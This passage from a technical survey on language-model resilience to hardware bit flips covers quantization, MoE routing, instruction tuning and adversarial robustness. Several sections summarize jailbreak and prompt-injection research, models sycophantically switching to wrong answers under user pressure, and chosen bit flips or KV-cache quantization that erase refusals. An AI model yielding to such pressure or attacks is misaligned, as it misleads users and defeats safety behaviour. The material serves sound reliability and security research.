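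Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where their mixture-of-experts model did slightly worse than a dense one, though it did better on translation and question answering. In their account, the error from one faulty expert fills a whole column of the output, so it affects every token and changes the choices of later routers. The model answers a multiple-choice question in one pass over the whole prompt, and some of the prompt's tokens almost certainly use the faulty expert. In a longer answer, each new token has only about a one in four chance of using it. When they placed memory faults in the routers, at least one choice of expert changed in 78.6% of the runs. Huang and colleagues also found the router sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random bit flip seldom hits it.

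The most likely explanation for the conflict is the choice of models. Phi-3.5-MoE is Microsoft's own model with 41.9 billion weights, while Sun and colleagues used an 18.4-billion-weight model that an individual user had published on Hugging Face. Phi-3.5-MoE also starts from a higher accuracy on ARC, 90.43% against 85.20% for the dense Phi, and its correct options may lead by a wider margin, which a fault would have to overcome. The task and the measure can't explain the conflict, because both studies include ARC and report accuracy. The fault model is also an unlikely cause. Sun and colleagues flip two bits and Huang and colleagues flip one, but a second flip should hurt both kinds of model, not reverse their order.

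## Adversarial robustness compared with resilience to random faults

Adversarial robustness is how well a model behaves when someone chooses an input, or some other change, to make it fail, while resilience to random faults is how well it behaves when the change happens by chance. The evidence gives little reason to infer either property from the other. Tests on hostile inputs are far more common than tests of resilience to faults, but a good result on them may not mean that a model can also withstand faults.

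### The worst case and the average case

Both definitions use a loss L, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse. A simple choice is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. For a model with weights w, the adversarial loss is

A(w) = E [ max { L(w; x′, y) : x′ ∈ S(x) } ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the correct response, and S(x) is the set of changed prompts that an attacker may substitute for x. The attacker picks the x′ in S(x) with the highest loss, and E averages that loss over the test prompts. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) uses this form for image classifiers, where x′ is x + δ and δ is a change to the pixels no larger than a limit ε. Researchers who study language models have to define S(x) differently because text has no pixels, for instance as every rewording that keeps the same request.

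For random faults, the prompt stays as the user wrote it and the disturbance comes from the hardware:

F(w) = E [ L(w, f; x, y) ]

The new symbol f is a single fault or a pattern of faults, including where and when they occur and which bits flip. It is drawn at random from a probability distribution P, and E now averages over faults as well as prompts. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, use a distribution in which every stored bit of every weight flips with the same probability p. With W weights of m bits each, the expected number of flips is p × m × W. They estimate the average from 50 random patterns.

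An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose that every fault adds 0.05 to the loss of model A, while one fault in twenty adds 1 to the loss of model B and the rest add nothing. The average added loss is 0.05 for both, but only model B ever fails badly. A fuller description therefore includes the tail of the distribution, which is the probability that the loss exceeds some threshold t:

T(w, t) = Pr [ L(w, f; x, y) > t ]

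*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) defines resilience by a bound rather than an average. It calls a network fault tolerant if its output with faults stays within a fixed distance of its output without them. If the bound must hold for every possible fault, this is another worst-case condition. A single flip in a top exponent bit would make nearly any BF16 language model fail it, however rare such flips are.

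### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a transformation of a harmful prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge, which may be another model, finds that the response fulfils the original request. In terms of A(w), the loss is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, so it does not measure whether ordinary answers are correct.

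The survey describes language models as "highly susceptible" to jailbreaks and finds that research on defences lags far behind research on attacks, partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Most evaluations report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 5 defences with a wider set of measures, and the results often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone. For example, an attack can look very effective in one set of runs and then fail to reproduce.

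*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) applies five families of attack to seven models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. The models have 3 to 14 billion weights, close to the size that an edge device can run. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and the ranking of the models changed when the researchers measured success differently on the same responses. The ranking is therefore a weak basis for predicting how well a model tolerates hardware faults.

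In prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile text in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail. The user's request may be harmless, like asking for a summary, but the worst-case formula still applies because the attacker chose the text for its effect. S(x) is limited to changes in the outside material.

### False context and pressure to agree

Text can also mislead a model without asking for anything forbidden. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements about facts such as the capital of Russia and recorded how often the models repeated the falsehood. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 764 to 870 prompts. One test used a single false sentence, and the other used a longer passage that supported the same falsehood with invented evidence. The table gives the percentage of prompts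 on which the model followed the false text.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruction-tuned | Passage, base | Passage, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false sentence, but it gave them almost no protection against a well-written false passage. Pandere and colleagues note that terse, unsupported claims are common in prompt injection. Their prompts contained false facts but no hidden instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tuned model would follow an injected command. They also omitted the chat format that people normally use with instruction-tuned models, which may have affected those models' responses.

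Pressure from the user can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights on two-option questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. When the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert, the models switched to it 55% of the time, compared with 47% when the user claimed to be very sure of the wrong answer and 17% when the user claimed to be very unsure. Social details that endorsed no answer, such as the user being a professor, had an effect in fewer than 1% of cases.

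Where a base model and its instruction-tuned version both knew the answer, tuning reduced the rate of switching answers under pressure from 23.3% to 16.3%. The benefit depended on model size. When De Marez and colleagues compared models under the kind of pressure that affected each one most, the tuned version did better in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer, and tuning made some of those small models much easier to sway. Small models are the most likely to run on edge devices, so a buyer can't assume that the tuned version is more robust, even against pressure from users.

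De Marez and colleagues also measured why models switch. For a correct answer a and a wrong answer b, they define the model's margin as

S = log P(a) − log P(b)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The model switches if the pressure moves S by more than its starting value. Instruction tuning increased the starting margin by a median of 10.75, which is a very large lead. But the margins of the tuned models were also spread about 3.9 times as widely, and pressure moved them further. Relative to that spread, the tuned models were about as easy to push as the base models. They held out more often because they started further ahead.

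### Does robustness to inputs carry over to faults?

Robustness to misleading sentences may carry over to small numerical errors, because a larger margin (the top-scoring token's lead) should protect against both. The exception is a margin that is larger only because all the scores are. If every score is 3.9 times as large, an error that arises earlier in the model also reaches the scores 3.9 times as large, and the extra lead gives no protection against it. After De Marez and colleagues corrected for the spread of the scores, the margin had still grown by 1.10 standard deviations. Some protection against small errors is therefore plausible, though their experiment involved no faults.

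Zhang and colleagues give a more general argument, based on a linear layer. If the layer computes Wx, a change δ in the input adds Wδ to the result, and a change δ in the weights adds δx. In either case, the later layers receive the correct result plus an error. If training makes those layers tolerant of errors from the input, they may also tolerate errors from the weights. In hardware research, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) mentions earlier arguments that adversarial robustness and robustness to random corruption are related.

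The best evidence for a connection between adversarial robustness and fault resilience comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that repeatedly makes a small, harmful change to the weights and trains the network to perform well despite it. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised an image classifier's accuracy on adversarial inputs from 3.4% to 25.4% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. Training directly on adversarial images raised accuracy under attack to between 52.4% and 57.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 12 to 18 percentage points.

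In that result, making a model robust to weight changes also helped against altered inputs. Predicting fault resilience from jailbreak tests requires the reverse, and even the first effect is unreliable. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight changes during training somewhat improved robustness to adversarial images, but large ones reduced it because the network had to use its capacity to resist them. Stutz and colleagues trained image classifiers with random bit flips in the weights and found "no impact" on their resistance to random bit flips in the stored images. With 0.1% of the image bits flipped, the error rate was 10.8% without this training and 11.0% to 11.3% with it.

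Most studies that tested whether training against adversarial inputs also protects a network from weight changes found that it made the network more vulnerable. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on adversarial images of handwritten digits. Under harmful weight changes, it was less accurate than a network with ordinary training. Those changes were small, deliberate adjustments to all the weights at once, unlike a random bit flip, which alters a single weight and can alter it by a large amount.

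Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated a hardware fault more closely by setting randomly chosen weights to zero. Their network also classified handwritten digits, and the version trained on hostile images again failed sooner. The gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Results varied widely between the five runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, average accuracy was 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points. The version trained on hostile images also had five extra rounds of training, which may explain part of the gap. Duddu and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training lowers fault tolerance, but they used the gap between training and test accuracy as a proxy for fault tolerance.

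All these experiments used image classifiers, most of them tiny compared with language models, so they don't show that a language model that resists jailbreaks well is more fragile under faults. But the argument that adversarial robustness carries over to hardware faults requires evidence that training on adversarial inputs helps against damaged weights, and the closest experiments suggest the opposite.

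The argument also requires faults to cause errors about as large as those from hostile inputs. Setting a typical weight of 0.02 to zero changes it by 0.02, while flipping its top exponent bit in BF16 raises it to about 7 × 10^36. No prompt produces an error of that size in a model with intact weights, because every token enters the model as a fixed list of moderate numbers. Training on hostile prompts therefore never exposes the later layers to such an error. A wrong weight also affects later users, while a hostile prompt normally has no effect after its conversation ends.

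Defences against hostile inputs also take intact weights for granted. Xu and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they act, and few of them would help against a fault:

- A filter on incoming prompts finds nothing suspicious in a harmless prompt, and a fault that strikes afterwards bypasses it.
- Safety instructions in the system prompt, the developer's standing text at the start of a conversation, work only if the model can still follow them.
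- Further training stores the tendency to refuse in the weights, where a flip can damage it.
- Controls on the choice of tokens can steer the model away from harmful words, but a wrong number in a calculation is not a harmful word.
- A filter on finished responses can block dangerous text whatever caused it, so this protection partly carries over. It still has no reason to block a fluent wrong answer to an ordinary question.

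Most prompts to a deployed model are ordinary questions. If one in a thousand prompts to a home assistant is hostile and all prompts take about the same time to process, about 999 of every thousand random computational faults will occur during harmless requests, such as converting a recipe to metric units. A jailbreak test contains only harmful requests, so even a perfect score doesn't show how the model behaves in those 999 cases.

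### Chosen flips and random flips

Adversarial robustness is harder to compare with resilience to random faults when the attacker changes the hardware rather than the input. A few deliberately chosen bit flips can badly damage a language model, including its ability to refuse harmful requests. In *One Bit-flip Away from Collapse*, a review of AI on edge hardware, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) warn that soft errors and deliberate attacks can both cause severe degradation or complete failure. However, a random soft error is much less likely to do so than a deliberate attack.

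An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can target the ones that cause damage, whereas random faults hit them only by chance. A BF16 model with 8 billion weights has 8 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.28 × 10^11 stored bits. If the damage requires flipping one particular bit, a random flip has one chance in 1.28 × 10^11 of hitting it, or about 8 × 10^−12. If it requires flipping three particular bits, three random flips could hit them in any of six orders, so the chance is 6 / (1.28 × 10^11)^3, or about 3 × 10^−33.

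If any of M different bits would ruin the answer when flipped alone, a random flip among the model's 1.28 × 10^11 stored bits ruins it with probability M / (1.28 × 10^11). A successful attack with one flip shows only that M is at least 1. The risk from random faults depends on the size of M, and here the number format matters much more than any attacker's skill. One stored bit in sixteen, or 8 billion in total, is a top exponent bit. A random flip is therefore 8 billion times as likely to hit one of these as to hit the single bit that an attacker would pick.

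If every flip of the top exponent bit ruined the answer, each random flip in the weights would have a 6.25% chance of ruining it. A model that starts at 65.5% accuracy would then lose about 4.1 points. The real risk may be lower, and Phi lost only 1.6 points in Huang and colleagues' single-flip test.

Stutz and colleagues compared chosen and random bit flips in an image classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights. With 320 chosen flips, its error rate rose from about 5% to 91%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Random flips in 0.5% of the bits, or about 220,000 flips, raised the average error only to 11%, even though there were nearly 700 times as many. That ratio would not hold for a BF16 language model. The classifier's weights were integers, which limits the damage from any one flip, whereas 220,000 random flips in BF16 weights would hit about 14,000 top exponent bits.

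A similar contrast appears inside an instruction-tuned language model, although the experiment involved no bit flips. Pandere and colleagues identified the five attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that did most to make Gemma-3-4B follow the text of the prompt, and replaced their outputs with average values. The tuned model then followed a false sentence 34 percentage points less often, which almost eliminated the behaviour. The average change was zero when they did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same half of the model, so a behaviour can depend on very few components and still survive most random damage.

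Training on random faults can nevertheless help against faults chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues kept their classifier's weights within a narrow range during training, which reduced the error rate after 320 chosen bit flips from 91% to 61%. Adding random bit flips to the training reduced it further, to 34%. They note that this is unusual, because training on random changes to images generally doesn't protect against adversarial images. They trained this classifier on about 880,000 random flips at a time, and that large number may have compensated for the flips not being targeted.

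Random testing can't rule out a disastrous bit. Even 13 million random single flips, as many as all the faults in Sun and colleagues' experiments, would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a particular bit in the 8-billion-weight model. A test of that size can estimate the average loss well, and the tail down to events of about one in a million, but it would almost certainly miss the worst case.

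## Quantization and bit flips

Developers routinely quantize models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. Most models tolerate this well even though it alters every weight, which suggests that they might also tolerate a random bit flip. The evidence mostly supports this for flips in the stored integers. But a quantized model also contains shared scale factors and some ordinary 16-bit numbers, and tests of quantized models have rarely injected faults into those.

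### How quantization works

Most methods replace each weight w with a small integer q and recover an approximation of the weight with the formula

w ≈ s(q − z)

Here s is the scale factor, and z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for a weight of zero. A group of weights shares the same s and z. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, a thesis on the energy use of quantized language models, gives the usual way to set them:

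s = (w_max − w_min) / (q_max − q_min) and z = q_min − w_min / s

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.03 to 0.12 and the integers have four bits, so they run from 0 to 15. Then s = 0.15 / 15 = 0.01 and z = 3. To store a weight of 0.044, the software divides it by s to get 4.4, rounds that to 4 and adds z, which gives q = 7. When the model runs, the chip computes 0.01 × (7 − 3) = 0.04, so the weight is off by 0.004.

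Symmetric quantization sets z to 0 and uses integers on both sides of zero, such as −127 to 127. All the methods in Basta's thesis use it by default. A group can be a whole layer, one row or column of a weight matrix, or a block, typically of 32 to 128 weights. Smaller groups represent the weights more accurately but need more scale factors.

Post-training quantization quantizes a finished model without retraining it. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, set the integers so that each layer's output stays close to the original. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it, but this requires another round of training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Quantization-aware inference is a looser term for running a model in reduced precision with methods that limit the loss of accuracy, for example by keeping sensitive layers in 16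 bits. Many systems quantize only the weights and convert them back to 16-bit numbers just before each multiplication. Others also quantize the intermediate results or the KV cache.

The savings from quantization matter most on edge devices. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB in 16-bit form and about 4.5 GB in a typical 4-bit form. The 4-bit form also uses less energy, because the chip fetches the weights again for every token and has less data to fetch each time. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) put the energy used by one access to main memory at 1 to 2 nanojoules, roughly a hundred times that of an access to the chip's internal cache.

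### Low precision without faults

Careful quantization usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Basta compared ten post-training configurations on five models with 1 to 14 billion weights. On short texts, the best 8-bit methods used as little as a quarter of the energy of 32-bit inference, with negligible loss of accuracy. Basta also summarizes a larger evaluation of 11 model families by Li and colleagues (2024), in which four-bit weights generally caused almost no loss of accuracy and large models tolerated coarser rounding than small ones.

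Accuracy scores can miss other damage, including the loss of refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They quantized only the KV cache and left the weights in 16 bits. Their main measure was the share of harmful requests that a model refused at full precision but fulfilled with the quantized cache.

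With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and developers commonly check it after quantizing. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose sharply, to 31.0, with a 3-bit cache, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

The cache bit width at which models failed also varied. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at three bits and 91.8% at two. Qwen-2.5-7B already failed at six bits, and at four it lost 90.3%. With a 6-bit cache, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Perplexity rose about 1,800-fold in this case, which would have been a clear warning.

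Xu and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to shared scale factors. A few features in the cache have much larger values than the rest, and the shared scale has to cover them. If the largest value is 70 and the integers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 10, and every value smaller than 5 in magnitude rounds to zero. In some models, the features that matter for refusing have such small values, and giving each feature its own scale restores most of the refusals. This didn't work for Qwen, but keeping the cache of its first two layers in 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%.

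Quantizing the weights can also weaken refusals. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Kejia Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that safety degraded consistently across 66 quantized variants. A developer who checks only accuracy may therefore release a model that is worse at refusing even before any hardware fault occurs.

### Rounding errors and flipped bits

Plain rounding moves each weight within the group's range by at most s/2, half the quantization step. This error affects nearly every weight and is the same in every copy of the model, so developers can measure its effects before release by testing the exact model they ship, provided they test the right behaviour. A bit flip changes one number on one device after release, so ordinary tests of the finished model don't include it.

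A bit flip can also change a weight by much more than rounding does. In the usual binary code for signed integers, the top bit is worth −128 in an 8-bit number and −8 in a 4-bit number, so flipping it changes the weight by 128 or 8 quantization steps. The table compares the two formats under symmetric quantization.

| | 8-bit weight | 4-bit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight in the group | 127s | 7s |
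| Largest rounding error | 0.5s | 0.5s |
| Change if the lowest bit flips | s | s |
| Change if the top bit flips | 128s | 8s |
| Average change over all bits | about 32s | 3.75s |
| Average change as a share of the largest weight | 25% | 54% |

The step s is about 18 times as large in the 4-bit version because fewer integers cover the same range. In both formats, the worst flip changes a weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its group. That is tiny compared with the change from flipping the top exponent bit in BF16.

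In a 4-bit model, flipping one bit of an integer weight can add much less error to a linear layer's output than the rounding the model already tolerates. In a layer with 4,096 inputs of about the same size, each output is the sum of those inputs multiplied by 4,096 weights. If the rounding errors in the weights are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the quantization step, their average square is s²/12, and the total over the sum is 4,096 × s²/12, or about 341s². The worst integer flip, in the top bit of one weight, adds (8s)², or 64s², which is less than a fifth of the squared error from rounding.

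The same comparison works for an 8-bit model. A bit flip moves a weight by about the size of the largest weight in its group, while rounding the same weights to four bits would produce about seven times as much squared error in the affected output as the flip does. So if a model still works well at four bits, one flipped integer in its 8-bit version should rarely do much harm. Unlike success on jailbreak tests, success with quantization is evidence about random faults, at least of this type.

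The argument fails where one input is far larger than the others. Ren and colleagues found that every model they examined has a few columns of weights containing a single enormous value, which multiplies the largest intermediate result in the network. When they compressed Llama-2-7B with an existing method, one such column accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in the model's loss. A flip in one of these columns could do much more damage than calculated, but a random flip will seldom hit one.

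### When a scale factor flips

A bit flip in a scale factor changes every nonzero weight in the group. Suppose 32 four-bit weights share an FP16 scale of 0.01, so the largest possible weight is 0.07. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the scale by 65,536, so that weight becomes about 4,600, and the other nonzero weights grow by the same factor. Flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of every nonzero weight, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the weights.

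Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, give a formula for the probability that a random flip hits one of these shared numbers. If a group has n weights of b_w bits each, a scale of b_s bits and a zero-point of b_z bits, the probability is

(b_s + b_z) / (n × b_w + b_s + b_z)

In a block of 32 four-bit weights with a 16-bit scale and no zero-point, the scale takes up 16 / (128 + 16) = 16/144, or 11%, of the bits. Q4_0 uses this layout. It is a simple format in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on personal computers. Two newer formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, use 8-bit scales and store each weight as a four-bit floating-point number instead of an integer. *Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026) describes MXFP4 as widely used in neural-network inference. *ReSET* (2026) describes the layouts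 of both formats, of which NVFP4 uses smaller groups.

| Layout | Weights per group | Bits per group | Shared bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 32 | 144 | 16 | 11.1% |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 136 | 8 | 5.9% |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 72 | 8 | 11.1% |
| 4-bit weights in groups of 128, 16-bit scale | 128 | 528 | 16 | 3.0% |
| One 8-bit layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, 32-bit scale, 8-bit zero-point | 16.8 million | 134 million | 40 | 0.00003% |

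Besides this share, the risk depends on how much a flip in the scale can change the weights, which differs between formats. The MXFP4 scale consists only of exponent bits, so any flip at least doubles or halves every weight in the group. It has the same exponent range as FP32, and flipping its top bit can multiply all 32 weights by 2^128. In NVFP4, each group's scale has only four exponent bits, which limits the factor to 256. But NVFP4 also has a global FP32 scale, and a flip in its top exponent bit could multiply all the weights that depend on it by 2^128.

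Larger groups make bit flips in the scales rarer but more harmful. These effects almost cancel, so the average number of weights changed by a random flip varies little with group size. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit scales, the average is 4.4 for groups of 32 and 4.8 for groups of 128, and it approaches 5 if the whole layer shares one scale. The worst case changes much more. With one scale for the whole layer, nearly every flip changes a single weight, but a very rare one corrupts millions.

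In some experimental formats, every bit is shared by several weights. SeedLM, the method that Ren and colleagues improve on, stores each block of eight weights as a 16-bit seed, three 4-bit coefficients and a 4-bit exponent. The seed generates a pattern of pseudo-random numbers, which the coefficients and exponent turn into the weights. The block has 32 bits, or four per weight, like a plain 4-bit format, but a flip in any of them can change all eight weights. Ren and colleagues argue that such widespread damage is easier to detect, although they did not test detection.

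### The dispute over protection

Sun and colleagues found that quantization protects language models from memory faults. When they injected their usual two-bit faults into Qwen2.5-7B, the 4-bit and 8-bit GPTQ versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy, while the BF16 version lost more. They attribute the difference to the quantized weights being integers, which have no exponent bits.

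They also compared floating-point formats on the same model. FP16 was the most resilient, followed by FP32 and then BF16. The bit layouts can explain this order. A random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit in FP32 as in BF16, because FP32 has twice as many bits. A hit is as likely in FP16 as in BF16, but FP16's shorter exponent makes it far less harmful.

Huang and colleagues report almost the same ranking, with quantized integers first, then FP16, FP32 and BF16. They give no figures for the integers and don't say how they quantized them. For FP16, they measured the effect of each bit position by injecting computational faults into Phi-3.5-mini during prefill. Accuracy on BoolQ was 84.00% without faults, and flips in the top exponent bit reduced it to 62.79%. A random flip hits that bit one time in sixteen, so that bit should lower average accuracy under random flips by a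 sixteenth of this 21-point loss, or 1.3 points. They measured the same total loss for random bit positions in the same test, so the top exponent bit can account for all of it.

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), who present *BitFlipScope*, a method for locating and repairing corrupted parts of a model, write instead that quantization amplifies the impact of bit flips because each bit makes up a larger share of a weight with fewer bits. They give this as a reason for testing an 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B but don't compare it with a 16-bit version. In their experiments, a single flip reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the damaged model was probably no longer producing valid answers.

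Their reasoning holds between two integer formats. As a share of the largest weight in the group, the average flip is about twice as large at four bits as at eight. It doesn't hold for the change from 16-bit floating point to integers, because that change removes the exponent. The collapse to 3.2% is also weak evidence about random faults, because Karamat and colleagues used an attack method that searches for the most damaging bits to flip. Their result shows that an 8-bit model can have a disastrous bit, which is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that random flips almost never matter.

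Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, also question whether quantized networks are as robust as their reputation suggests. They simulated the logic gates of an integer multiplier in a small processor and forced one wire at a time to stay at 0 or 1. In 8-bit image classifiers trained on a ten-class dataset, accuracy fell by an average of about 73 percentage points. Most faults either did little harm or reduced the classifier to guessing.

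However, these faults were permanent, and every multiplication in the network's convolutional layers went through the broken circuit, whereas a transient fault would corrupt one multiplication out of millions. The experiment is a good argument against relying on quantization to protect a device with a damaged chip, but it doesn't contradict the results on single bit flips. Porsia and colleagues also cite work by Taheri and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to transient faults. In that work, single flips in the intermediate results of two small image classifiers did negligible harm at eight bits and lowered reliability by around 10% at four bits.

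A model can survive almost any single bit flip and still fail when many bits flip at once, which explains another apparent contradiction. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes an error-correcting scheme for weights, reports that unprotected 8-bit language models fell to chance accuracy at every nonzero random error rate it tested, up to 8%. In a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, an error rate of 8% means about 5 billion flipped bits, and even a rate of one in a million means 64,000.

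Bacellar and colleagues rank plain integers above integers with a scale and zero-point, and both above floating point. They tested small networks for tasks such as recognizing spoken keywords, and the floating-point versions collapsed once about one bit in 100,000 had flipped. The quantized versions kept working at considerably higher rates. Their more general claim, that fewer bits always give more resilience, is less certain for integers. If each bit flips with a small probability p, their formula gives an average squared error in a B-bit weight of about

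p × (4^B − 1) / 3

measured in steps of size s. This is far smaller for four bits than for eight. But the steps are also larger at four bits, and s has to be included to get the error in the weight itself. If the largest weight in the group is M, the result is about 1.35 × p × M² for eight bits and 1.73 × p × M² for four. By this measure, nearly all the protection comes from removing the exponent, and going from eight bits to four adds none. Bacellar and colleagues did find better survival at lower precision in their experiments, so other properties of those small networks may have contributed.

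### Which numbers the tests left out

Most of the evidence on both sides concerns bit flips in the quantized integers rather than in their scale factors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence against bit-flip attacks, is unusually explicit about this limit. It notes that one corrupted scale can affect a whole group of weights and claims no protection against such faults.

| Study | Where the faults occurred | Scale factors | Normalization weights and intermediate results |
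|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Random weights in linear layers | Not mentioned | Not tested in the quantized models |
| Huang and colleagues | Not specified for the integer ranking | Not mentioned | Intermediate results, in a model with some 8-bit layers |
| Karamat and colleagues | Chosen 8-bit weights | Not tested | Not tested |
| Porsia and colleagues | Every multiplication in the convolutional layers | Not tested | Intermediate results, with permanent faults |
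| *Rotated Robustness* | 8-bit weights in linear layers | Excluded | Not tested |

Including the scales would probably not overturn Sun and colleagues' result. Suppose faults strike in proportion to storage, each fault flips two bits of the same number, and every hit on the top exponent bit of a scale ruins the answer. With groups of 128 four-bit weights, 3.0% of faults would hit a scale and 12.5% of those would hit its top exponent bit, so about 0.4% of all faults would ruin the answer. The figure is 1.4% with groups of 32, compared with 12.5% for BF16 weights. Smaller changes to a scale might also do harm, but quantization should still provide substantial protection on average.

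A more serious gap in the evidence is that Sun and colleagues tested the quantized models only on four multiple-choice datasets, where even unquantized models usually lose little accuracy under faults. Repeating the GSM8K test on the quantized models would show much more clearly how far quantization helps, because the BF16 version of the same model lost the most accuracy there.

GPTQ and AWQ models also commonly keep the normalization weights, the embedding layer and the final layer in 16 bits. The normalization weights are too few to matter much for random faults, but the embedding layer can be large. In Llama-3.2-3B, it has 128,256 rows of 3,072 numbers, or 394 million weights, and the model reuses this matrix as its final layer. If developers compress the other 2.8 billion weights to 4.5 bits each, including scales, and leave this matrix in 16 bits, the matrix takes up about a third of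 the model's memory.

A random flip in that model has about a 2.5% chance of hitting a top exponent bit, compared with 6.25% for a model entirely in BF16. But the tests of quantized models left out the embedding matrix, where four out of five of those hits would land, with the rest in the scales. The damage could also be severe, because a huge number in one row of the matrix can give one token an enormous score at every step, and the final layer was already the weakest component in Chai and colleagues' experiments.

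Quantizing only the weights gives no direct protection against computational faults either, because the intermediate results remain in floating point. If the system quantizes those too, the effect of a fault depends on how the scale is set. A scale fixed in advance limits the damage, because the software clips any larger value to the top of the range. A scale computed from the current values can spread the error to other values. If a flip turns one value into 1,270, an 8-bit format needs a scale of 10, and every value in the group smaller than 5 in magnitude rounds to zero. In much the same way, the large features in the KV cache erased the small ones that some models needed for refusing.

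*From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) uses a more suitable method for studying these faults. The researchers injected transient and permanent faults into the storage elements of an AI accelerator that uses block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent. The prototype chip was too small for large language models, so for those they imitated the same hardware faults in software. Applying this method to the scales, embeddings and intermediate results of an ordinary 4-bit model would test the numbers that the GPTQ experiments left out.

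## Instruction tuning and the effect of faults

Many of the models in fault experiments so far were instruction-tuned, but the experiments mostly measured whether a model still gave correct answers. Tuning also teaches a model how to behave, and a fault could damage that behaviour while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Tuning could plausibly make a model more resilient to faults, but it could also add behaviour that faults can damage. The evidence for both is largely indirect because few experiments compare a tuned model with its own base version.

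### What tuning adds

At least five of the behaviours that tuning adds or strengthens could fail after a fault:

- Following the request, rather than merely continuing the text.
- Keeping a format. The user may want a single letter, or another program may need to read the reply.
- Stopping. The model ends its reply by producing a special end marker. If a fault lowers that marker's score, the model may ramble on until it reaches a length limit. If a fault raises the score, the reply may break off early.
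- Calling tools. To dim a lamp, the model writes the name of a function and its settings in a fixed syntax, and a program carries out the call. A missing bracket makes the call fail. A wrong number may pass unnoticed and set the lamp to 4% instead of 40%.
- Declining. A tuned model refuses some harmful requests and should resist prompt injection.

Developers often teach these behaviours first with example answers and then with people's preferences between answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, calls the second stage preference training. Neither stage seems to add much knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarizes a study in which Lin and colleagues (2024) compared models' token choices before and after instruction tuning. Most changes were in style, such as transitional words, while the knowledge came from the base model.

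Instruction tuning makes widespread changes inside the model. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) broke the weight matrices of the main linear layers into directions and their strengths. They found that further training rescales the strengths and rotates the directions in a coordinated way, and they conclude that the new behaviour depends mainly on the rotation. If so, a small change to one weight is unlikely to remove that behaviour. A fault would have to make the weight enormous or hit one of the few places where a small change matters.

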